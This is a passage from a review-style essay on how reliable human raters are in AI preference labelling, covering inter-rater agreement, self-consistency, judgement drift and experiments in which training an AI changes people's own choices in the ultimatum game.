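$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

This version is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss's kappa does the same for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for numerical scales. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When raters choose between two answers, chance agreement is about 50%, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, higher than the 0.33 above.

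Raw agreement can mislead badly when nearly every item belongs in one category. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one check, yet their kappa was −0.010 because they did not agree on the few exceptions. On another check they agreed 99.25% of the time, and their kappa was 0.985.

Test-retest consistency measures how often a rater repeats their own earlier judgements. If the first rater marks the 100 answers again a month later and gives 90 of them the same mark, the consistency is 90%. If every rater had the same 80% chance of choosing answer A each time, two raters would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and so would one rater asked twice. So when raters agree with themselves much more than with each other, they differ in some stable way, such as their values or their reading of the instructions.

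### Agreement rates since 2019

OpenAI published the first agreement rates for human feedback on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four texts and matched the researchers' choice less than half the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers compared pairs of summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

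The InstructGPT contractors who produced training data agreed with each other at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who did not take the screening test, and that group agreed more often, 77.3% of the time. So screening did not obviously select people who would agree with each other.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. The researchers had not filtered workers by agreement. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so a change in one person's standard could noticeably affect the labels.

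In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one combined verdict. Students in *RMB* (2024) agreed far more about harmlessness than about helpfulness. But they first read key points written by an AI model, which may have pulled them towards the same choice.

Recent agreement rates come from more specialised tasks. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared long research reports, with three judging each pair. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions and includes a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs, or about 67. With so few pairs, the true rate could be ten points higher or lower.

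| Source | Who agreed | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other, four options | 60% | 0.47 |
| Same | Researchers with hired labellers, four options | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
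| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one combined verdict | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Same | Crowdworkers, helpfulness and safety separately | 69.00%, 66.53% | 0.38, 0.33 |
| *RMB* | Students, on helpfulness and harmlessness | 70%, 86% | 0.40, 0.72 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 0.43 |
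| *LegalRewardBench* | Human checkers | about 80% | 0.60 |

The last column is approximate and assumes that random choices would match 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. Agreement on two-way choices has mostly stayed between 60% and 80% since 2020. The tasks have become harder over that time, from short summaries to research reports, so the flat rate may hide some improvement.

Crowdworkers agreed less when they scored answers on a scale in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), in which 468 people rated 900 AI assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. The alpha between one person's scores and the average of the others' was 0.320, compared with 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the human average. This doesn't prove that o3 judged better, because a model with little random error can predict a group's average better than a typical member does, even if the group is wrong.

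For the research reports, the researchers treated 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, but a model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. In the earlier example, raters who each choose A 80% of the time agree with each other only 68% of the time, while a model that always chose A would match 80% of their labels.

Disagreement limits how closely a reward model can fit its data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined an open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's published set of 160,800 preference pairs. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of those pairs. They call this "alignment resistance", but they attribute part of it to ambiguous pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model scored correctly both before and after training on this data, but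 on only 34% of the pairs it got wrong both times. Many of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be due to doubtful labels.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

All these measures assume that the rater had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. People answer questions they have no opinion on because they want to cooperate or don't want to seem ignorant.

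One paper places ratings on a scale from no preference to a genuine one. To illustrate this, it uses PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100, and reports 44 cases where one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Type | What the rater does | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Gives a score without having an opinion | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
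| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Has a real view that is still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

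The researchers sorted the cases by judgement. They classed contradictory scores for greetings as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them, so the method itself partly creates the link between bland content and missing opinions. They studied only inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common each type is among all ratings. Some of the variation may also come from uncertainty about the scale, since scoring a greeting out of 100 is an odd task.

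The estimate of how often people contradict themselves depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. In the main PRISM analysis, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 closely matched cases (20%). In a wider search in the appendix, the figure is 55% of about 44,000 pairs, but these probably include different replies to similar prompts, which may deserve different scores. Even among the 136 cases, only 65 involved identical replies.

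In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to make the same request in different words. Within these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording. In four other pairs, where the same researcher judged one prompt clearly worse, 7.9% of ratings were more than 15 points higher for the other prompt.

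Averaging over many raters removes only some of this inconsistency. For two equivalent questions about security research, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, 24% changed their score by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7 because the wording pushed many raters in the same direction.

The abstract overstates the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. It reports that doing so flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. But the 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

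The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. The majority choice flipped on 17 prompts when the raters were drawn from the consistent half instead of from all raters, and on 11 when they were drawn from the inconsistent half. The published percentage seems to add the two counts, giving 28 of about 150 prompts. If so, removing only the inconsistent raters would flip about 11%. Removing a random half would probably also flip some close cases, but the researchers give no figure for that.

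The measure of inconsistency is open to question. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A rater who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious one at 80 looks inconsistent by this measure, even if both scores are careful and stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF tasks, especially those where one answer is clearly better, plausibly rest on stable preferences, and that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question about values. They are most concerned about judgements of harm, politics and emotional support. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. In 2020, OpenAI's summarisation researchers found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate.

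### Asking the same person twice

The clearest repeat test of preferences between two answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

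People repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". That difference is consistent with weak preferences being less stable, though it could be chance in a sample this small. These people knew what they had wanted from each query, while contractors often don't know what the strangers whose prompts they judge wanted.

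Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found higher stability in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again later in the same sitting, with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 repeats and were never more than one point away. The raters judged similarity, not preference, and had little time to forget their first ratings, so the study doesn't contradict the 68% result.

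It is more useful for comparing people with themselves and with each other. Overall scores from two different raters were within one point of each other 78% of the time, compared with 100% when the same rater repeated a rating. At least in that study, raters seem to have applied steady but different standards.

If ordinary raters change about a third of their choices in three days, a similar number of changes after six months is evidence of drift only if they mostly go in one direction, for example towards longer answers. Developers could get a baseline by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items in a 10,000-label project adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

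### Expertise and difficulty

Experts do not consistently agree with each other more than other raters do. The 16 experts who compared research reports agreed about as often as InstructGPT's contractors, although they were judging much longer texts. Their agreement varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public judged 209 pairs of answers to questions on subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and preferred opposite answers on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other declared a tie. Training seems to have affected whether people noticed a difference more than which answer they preferred.

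Those studies measure agreement, and experts can agree and still be wrong. There is less evidence on accuracy. The *HumanAgencyBench* researchers read cases where crowdworkers and the AI judge disagreed, and tended to side with the AI. They suggested that the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or spent too little time. Measuring errors caused by persuasive answers requires experiments with known correct answers.

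Agreement depends heavily on difficulty. In OpenAI's summarisation work, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the effect of discussion more strictly, on judgements of the quality of AI safety research proposals.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and had an AI model write 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between one researcher and the two in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's arguments.

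Researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time before discussion, barely above chance, and 49% of the time after it. Agreement rose only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Discussion may therefore increase agreement among the people who take part but not their agreement with other experts.

The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree on these pairs 77% of the time. A more conventional method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The team tested the confidence and score-gap filters on the same data, so the 77% estimate may be slightly too high. It applies only to pairs where an expert was sure. On ordinary pairs, the experts did only slightly better than chance. The best AI model tested,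 Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the benchmark labels 60% of the time.

More time might have helped. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of individual work and 60 minutes of discussion for each group of 15 proposals.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some researchers object that disagreement between raters often reflects real differences in values, and that developers should preserve it by training personalised models or reward models that represent a range of opinion. The consistent differences between raters in Qiu and colleagues' study show that not all disagreement is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this objection for genuine preferences but argue that it doesn't apply to ratings that don't reflect an opinion.

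Raters may share values but interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will look consistent when they rate the same items again. When interpretations differ, the developer should clarify the instructions before building a separate model for each rater.

Clearer instructions can greatly reduce disagreement between raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts and compared their labels with those of AI models and crowdworkers. On one task, adding definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the three researchers' agreement with each other from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than recent AI models did, but the crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the other coders.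 Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into a category raises agreement but may make the labels less valid.

Baig and colleagues' recorded discussions show that even experts can disagree for quite different reasons. An AI model sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers made different empirical predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which is the kind of disagreement the objection is about. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, so keeping every disagreement would also preserve misreadings.

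In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were also more lenient. A developer who removed them would get more consistent labels but also a stricter standard of harm, without having decided that the stricter standard was right. Raters' age, politics, education and other recorded traits predicted little of their inconsistency.

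## Studies that follow the same raters over time

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers on two occasions. If 16 people switch in each direction, those people were inconsistent but the group's preference has not moved. If 24 switch from A to B and 8 switch from B to A, support for B has risen by 16 percentage points, the pattern drift would produce. Three recent studies followed the same people for long enough to look for such shifts, one through a single sitting, one for about eight days and one for about three weeks. None of them followed people whose ratings train a language model.

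### Kidney choices over eight days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions, about two days apart. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

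Six comparisons came up twice in every session, in shuffled layouts that made them hard to recognise. On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. A rate of 20% implies that about as many answers would change between two occasions as in the three-day test with people's own ChatGPT queries, where 32% changed.

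This measure can't detect drift, because a person who chose A five times and then B five times gets the same score as one who alternated. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). If people varied at random around a fixed standard, the length of the gap wouldn't matter, so this is evidence of real but weak drift.

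People changed in different ways. Those who answered the repeated comparisons most steadily relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them, while those who were unsteady on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. Keswani and colleagues report no group-wide shift towards one kind of patient. Changes in different directions would largely cancel out in a reward model fitted to everyone's labels, but would matter for a model fitted to one person.

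The researchers also tested whether a model of someone's choices becomes less accurate over time. They trained a model on each person's choices from a single session and measured its errors on later sessions. In the least steady group, errors grew with the number of choices since training in three of four tests. For models trained on the first session, the fitted trend implies that this group's error rate rose by roughly four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later choice, compared with about two points in the steadiest group. These estimates assume that the regression used natural logarithms.

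The groups differ partly because of how the researchers formed them. They classified a person as unsteady partly because the models from that person's successive sessions disagreed, so an early model was bound to predict their later choices poorly. The growth in errors is more informative, because purely random changes would make predictions about equally bad in every later session.

### Subtracting the change in a control item

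*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows how drift in raters' judgment can look like progress in an AI system. Zhang, Wang and Chen asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper, all in the same format. As a control, each person saw the same published idea in both rounds, without being told that it would return.

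Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to adjust the program that picked the AI ideas. The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but this may not show an improvement, because the score of the control idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points.

The correction works on each person separately. For example, a researcher might rate the AI ideas 5.0 on average in the first round and 5.8 in the second, and the control idea 7 and then 7.5.

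1. The AI ideas rose by 0.8.
2. The control idea rose by 0.5. It was the same idea, so the rise must come from the researcher.
3. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.8 leaves a gain of 0.3 for the AI ideas.

Averaged over all 63 people, the result was 0.29 − 0.44, or about −0.15 (−0.156 before rounding). The apparent gain was gone.

The subtraction assumes that a person's change in generosity applies equally to every idea, and it depends heavily on one control rating per person per round. A person's two ratings of the control typically differed by about two points, so the average change over 63 people is uncertain by about 0.28, about as much as the apparent gain of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the control idea's rating runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes no rise. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the original 0.29. The study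 therefore gives good reason to distrust the gain, but it doesn't show that the gain was unreal or firmly establish the drift in its title.

Familiarity could also make the correction too large. People had seen the control before, but on average more than half of the second-round AI ideas were new to them. If people rate an idea higher the second time they read it, the control's rating would rise for a reason that didn't apply to the new ideas. Zhang and colleagues had another 24 people rate seven identical ideas twice, and the ratings rose by only 0.13. But the interval extends to 0.51, so familiarity could still account for the whole 0.44.

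The participants also scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. The weight each quality carried in the overall score did not change significantly between rounds, and any drift was in how generously people scored.

A general change in a rater's generosity doesn't affect the preference labels used to train language models, because they depend only on the gap between two scores. It does affect marks on a fixed scale, such as the 1 to 7 scores in Project Lily. A change in priorities can still affect comparisons, and Keswani and colleagues found such changes in some of the people choosing between patients.

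### How many repeated comparisons a developer would need

The old comparisons that developers could mix into each batch would serve as the same kind of control. The developer would count how many choices switch in each direction. Suppose 32% of choices change between two occasions for random reasons, with switches equally likely each way. Over *n* repeated comparisons, the net shift then has a standard error of

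$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32}{n}}$$

A shift of about twice that size would be hard to explain by chance.

| Repeated comparisons | Standard error | Shift needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 11 points |
| 500 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

Five hundred repeats would detect the earlier hypothetical case in which habituation lowers the careful answer's share of wins from 73% to 64%, but only if the repeated pairs set careful answers against breezy ones. Pairs that differ only in factual accuracy would not reveal a growing taste for breezy answers. If raters' preferences shift together, the true uncertainty would also be larger than the table shows.

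### Accuracy within one sitting

When items have known answers, researchers can measure whether a rater is getting worse without repeating items. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reanalysed the work of 2,571 crowdworkers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. They compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images and the second 100.

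Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks, so those checks would have missed half of the large declines. If every worker had the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce about two drops of that size, though it would produce more among less accurate workers. Mou and colleagues do not say how many workers improved by as much, so we can't tell from their figures whether workers generally became less accurate.

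The individual workers' records look more like lapses of attention than changes in their standards. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% around the middle of the session and then recovered completely.

Their proposed remedy builds on learning to defer, a method in which a program either answers a question itself or passes it to a person. The usual version assumes the person's reliability is fixed. The new version estimates it at each moment and passes on a question only when the person is at least as likely as the program to be right. A program that is 90% sure of its answer would defer to a worker who is currently right 95% of the time, but not to the same worker an hour later if their accuracy had dropped to 70%.

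Most of the tests used simulated workers whose accuracy followed the curves of three real workers. For the worker whose accuracy fell sharply, the combined system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% when it did not account for time. Replaying the three workers' real answers gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance.

In the simulations, removing all feedback about the worker's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The program had mostly learned in training when that particular worker would tire, which a company wouldn't know about a new rater. Preference labels also often have no correct answer to check them against. The method could therefore help schedule fact-checking or code review, but it can't detect a rater whose taste has changed.

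### Standards that form while people grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people may not have a settled standard until they start grading. They watched nine software practitioners use a tool that turned their criteria and thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades into automatic tests of a model's output. The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

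The practitioners had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns.

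That is the clearest example in this research of a standard shifting towards what a model produces, though the shift might also be sensible if the original rule was stricter than the task required. One of the two raters also admitted twice to giving a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. This is a small example of a feedback habit, and a test-retest check would have counted it as good consistency.

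Shankar and colleagues' study was short, with some people grading for only about ten minutes, and no one graded the same outputs in a different order or alongside a different model. They doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs people happened to see, but they didn't test this. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) assumed that criteria keep changing and built a tool for developers to revise a model's instructions and test cases together.

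Shankar and colleagues note that instructors often revise a marking scheme to cover common errors as they work through a pile of assignments. A teacher can then re-mark the first few, but labels that a vendor delivered in the first week of a project stay as they are unless someone pays to redo them.

Large examinations have a harder version of the same problem because many markers share the scripts, and any of them may become harsher or more lenient over several weeks. Examination boards commonly mix scripts with agreed marks into each marker's allocation and check whether the marker departs from those marks. These control items have an advantage over the idea that Zhang and colleagues repeated, because senior examiners have already fixed the marks and the board can see whether a marker is moving towards or away from the intended standard.

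### When clear cases become rare

A rater's standard can also move because the mix of items changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, some students were shown fewer and fewer blue ones. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

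The students who saw a constant mix of dots ended with almost the same standard they started with, so making 1,000 judgements did not shift it. The other group's idea of blue widened as blue dots became rarer. This still happened when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they instructed and paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. The widening also occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed studies were ethical. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found it in judgements of mental illness too, though the effects were small.

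Something similar could happen to people who check a chatbot for harmful answers, since each round of training should make such answers rarer. Suppose reviewers correctly flag 20 answers in every 100. The next model gives only 2 harmful answers in 100, but the reviewers now also flag 6 mild ones, so the flag rate falls only to 8 in 100 and hides much of the improvement. If the flags become training data, the model after that will learn to avoid answers that the reviewers would originally have allowed.

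Whether this happens probably depends on whether reviewers are told when they are wrong. In airport baggage screening and similar searches, people usually become less likely to report a target when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reproduced both effects with the same dots. Without feedback, their 51 participants called more dots blue as blue dots became rare. When the program told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue.

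Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Their stricter standard also seemed to carry over when they later judged dots without feedback, so a rater might bring a standard from one project to the next.

Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices reading images became more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts became less willing. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). A contractor who receives no correction on individual labels more closely resembles the novices in these experiments, and would be more likely to widen the category.

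### Causes that these studies can't separate

A shift in someone's judgement could have several causes, each of which would leave a different pattern in a long enough record.

| Cause | Pattern to look for | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Fewer random changes, then a stable standard | Probably better |
| Fatigue | Decline within a sitting, recovery after rest | Worse |
| Changed values | A shift that lasts after rest and that the person can explain | Depends on the values |
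| Outside events | New and experienced raters shift at the same time | Could be either |
| Reading a model's answers | Only raters who read that model's answers shift | Could be either |

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the time of day, the gap between rounds or the neighbouring ideas explained the ratings of the control. All their participants read AI-generated ideas in the first round, which may have made the human-written idea look better by comparison. No group read only human ideas, so the study can't separate this effect from anything else that happened in those three weeks.

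The kidney study has a similar ambiguity. The people who came to rely on one fact may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer should ignore a change caused by fatigue but follow one that reflects what people care about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

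Both studies also lost many participants. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the kidney study, 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. Of the 41 faculty members who answered the first survey at Duke, 21 answered the second. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested than those who left. This problem would be worse in a labelling company's records, because companies drop raters whose labels they consider poor, and that alone could make the remaining raters look steady.

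Longer records would help describe drift, but they wouldn't show whether giving feedback to a model causes it. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign some people to train a model and others to do the same task without training one.

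## Experiments on people who train an AI and then stop

Since 2023, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have run randomised experiments in which they tell some people that their choices will train an AI, tell others nothing about training, and compare how the two groups play a simple bargaining game. In one series of experiments, they also invited people back a few days later, when nobody was training an AI. Those return sessions provide the most direct evidence so far that training an AI can give people a feedback habit that lasts after they stop.

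### Rejecting unfair offers to teach an AI

In the ultimatum game, two people divide a sum of money, here $10. One of them, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though someone who cared only about money would accept $1. One prominent theory is that unfair offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

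Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, randomly assigned 110 people to train an AI and 103 to a control group. Everyone played the responder for 24 rounds, 12 with an AI as proposer and 12 with another participant, and the offers ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers told the trainers that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session with larger bonuses, but did not explain how the AI would learn. In every round, the trainers saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI.

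The trainers rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the controls did (p = 0.01). The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. The gap on unfair offers was fairly small, about 0.36 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistics. Whether the proposer was an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

Trainers gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. The computer picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. If each amount came up equally often, a person who rejected all 12 unfair offers lost about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might not make the same choice for larger sums. This matters less for paid raters, who usually lose no money by choosing one answer over another.

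### Why trainers became stricter

The trainers may have acted out of self-interest. They expected to face the AI later, and it might offer them more if it had learned that low offers get rejected. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told 107 people that they would train an AI that only other participants would face. Another 127 people trained an AI for themselves, as before, and 101 were controls.

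Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than the controls, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between the two trainer groups. So people became stricter even when they would never meet the AI. Trainers were also less willing than controls to accept $4, which the researchers had counted as fair. Some trainers therefore seem to have raised the minimum offer they would accept, at least in this experiment. In the first experiment, trainers and controls accepted $4 equally often.

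People who trained an AI for others may still have hoped for something in return, since they might later face an AI that someone else had trained. They may also have felt watched. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprinted newspaper report, describes a later experiment without the webcam picture, in which trainers still gave up money to reject unfair offers. This makes feeling watched a less likely explanation, but the trainers still knew that someone would use their choices.

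Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, set up a version in which self-interest and fairness conflicted. This time the AI would learn to be the responder, and in a follow-up session the trainers or other participants would make offers to it. A trainer who accepted $2 would earn money now and could teach the AI to accept $2, then offer it $2 in the follow-up session and keep $8. A trainer who rejected the offer would earn nothing and make the AI harder to exploit later.

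Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is good evidence that people weren't calculating their personal gain. It is weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone could decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers.

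In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the original experiment may have brought out participants' natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives.

Some people may want to teach an AI harmful behavior rather than fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Like the experiments, the Tay episode suggests that people may behave differently when they know they are training a system.

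Treiman gives the example of people whose driving trains a self-driving car. If they drove more carefully than usual, the car might learn never to run a yellow light, which could be dangerous in a city where other drivers often do. A chatbot developer could have a similar problem if raters penalised jokes or blunt replies that they would enjoy in their own conversations.

### People who don't read the explanation

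People who press thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply may have only a vague idea of what their feedback is for, unlike paid raters. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested whether this matters. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether people could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants.

Most people opted in, but most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading played like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, the researchers compared a brief explanation with a detailed one. People spent a similar amount of time reading each, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount.

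Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes their behaviour only if they engage with the information. However, people chose for themselves whether to read it, and those who did may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Requiring a randomly chosen half of the participants to read the explanation would show whether reading it changes behaviour. The 2023 experiments offer some support for the researchers' view, because participants were randomly assigned to see a reminder in every round or not, and the reminded group became stricter.

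If engagement does matter, training an AI should affect contractors more than ordinary users. Contractors who spend hours applying written guidelines are more like the participants who read the explanation, while users who once agreed to a chatbot's terms and now press a feedback button are more like those who opted in without reading it. A developer who pooled labels from both groups would then be mixing two standards, even if all the raters had started with the same one.

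### Playing again two or three days later

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. People who believed they were training an AI became stricter about which offers they accepted, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained an AI in the first session stayed stricter.

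The first session took about five minutes, according to Government Technology, and people returned two or three days later. Kool told the newspaper that they played the same way as before. After that gap, a passing mood or mental rut from the first session is an unlikely cause. Random inconsistency doesn't explain the result either, because it would tend to shrink a difference between the groups.

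Random assignment makes the groups comparable less reliably in the second session than in the first, because people choose whether to return. If trainers who felt strongly about fairness were more likely to return than other trainers, but controls returned regardless of how they felt about it, the returning trainers would look stricter than the returning controls even if nobody had formed a habit. Comparing the first-session choices of people who returned with those of people who didn't would show whether this was a serious problem.

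This persistence would complicate one way of checking whether rating changes people's judgement. A developer could ask contractors to judge some answers as ordinary users, with a promise that nobody would train on the results. If the contractors still applied their new standard in this second task, the two sets of judgements would agree, and the developer might wrongly conclude that rating had changed nothing. The developer should therefore compare the contractors' judgements with those of similar people who have never trained an AI, or with the contractors' own judgements from before they started.

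### Habit and other explanations

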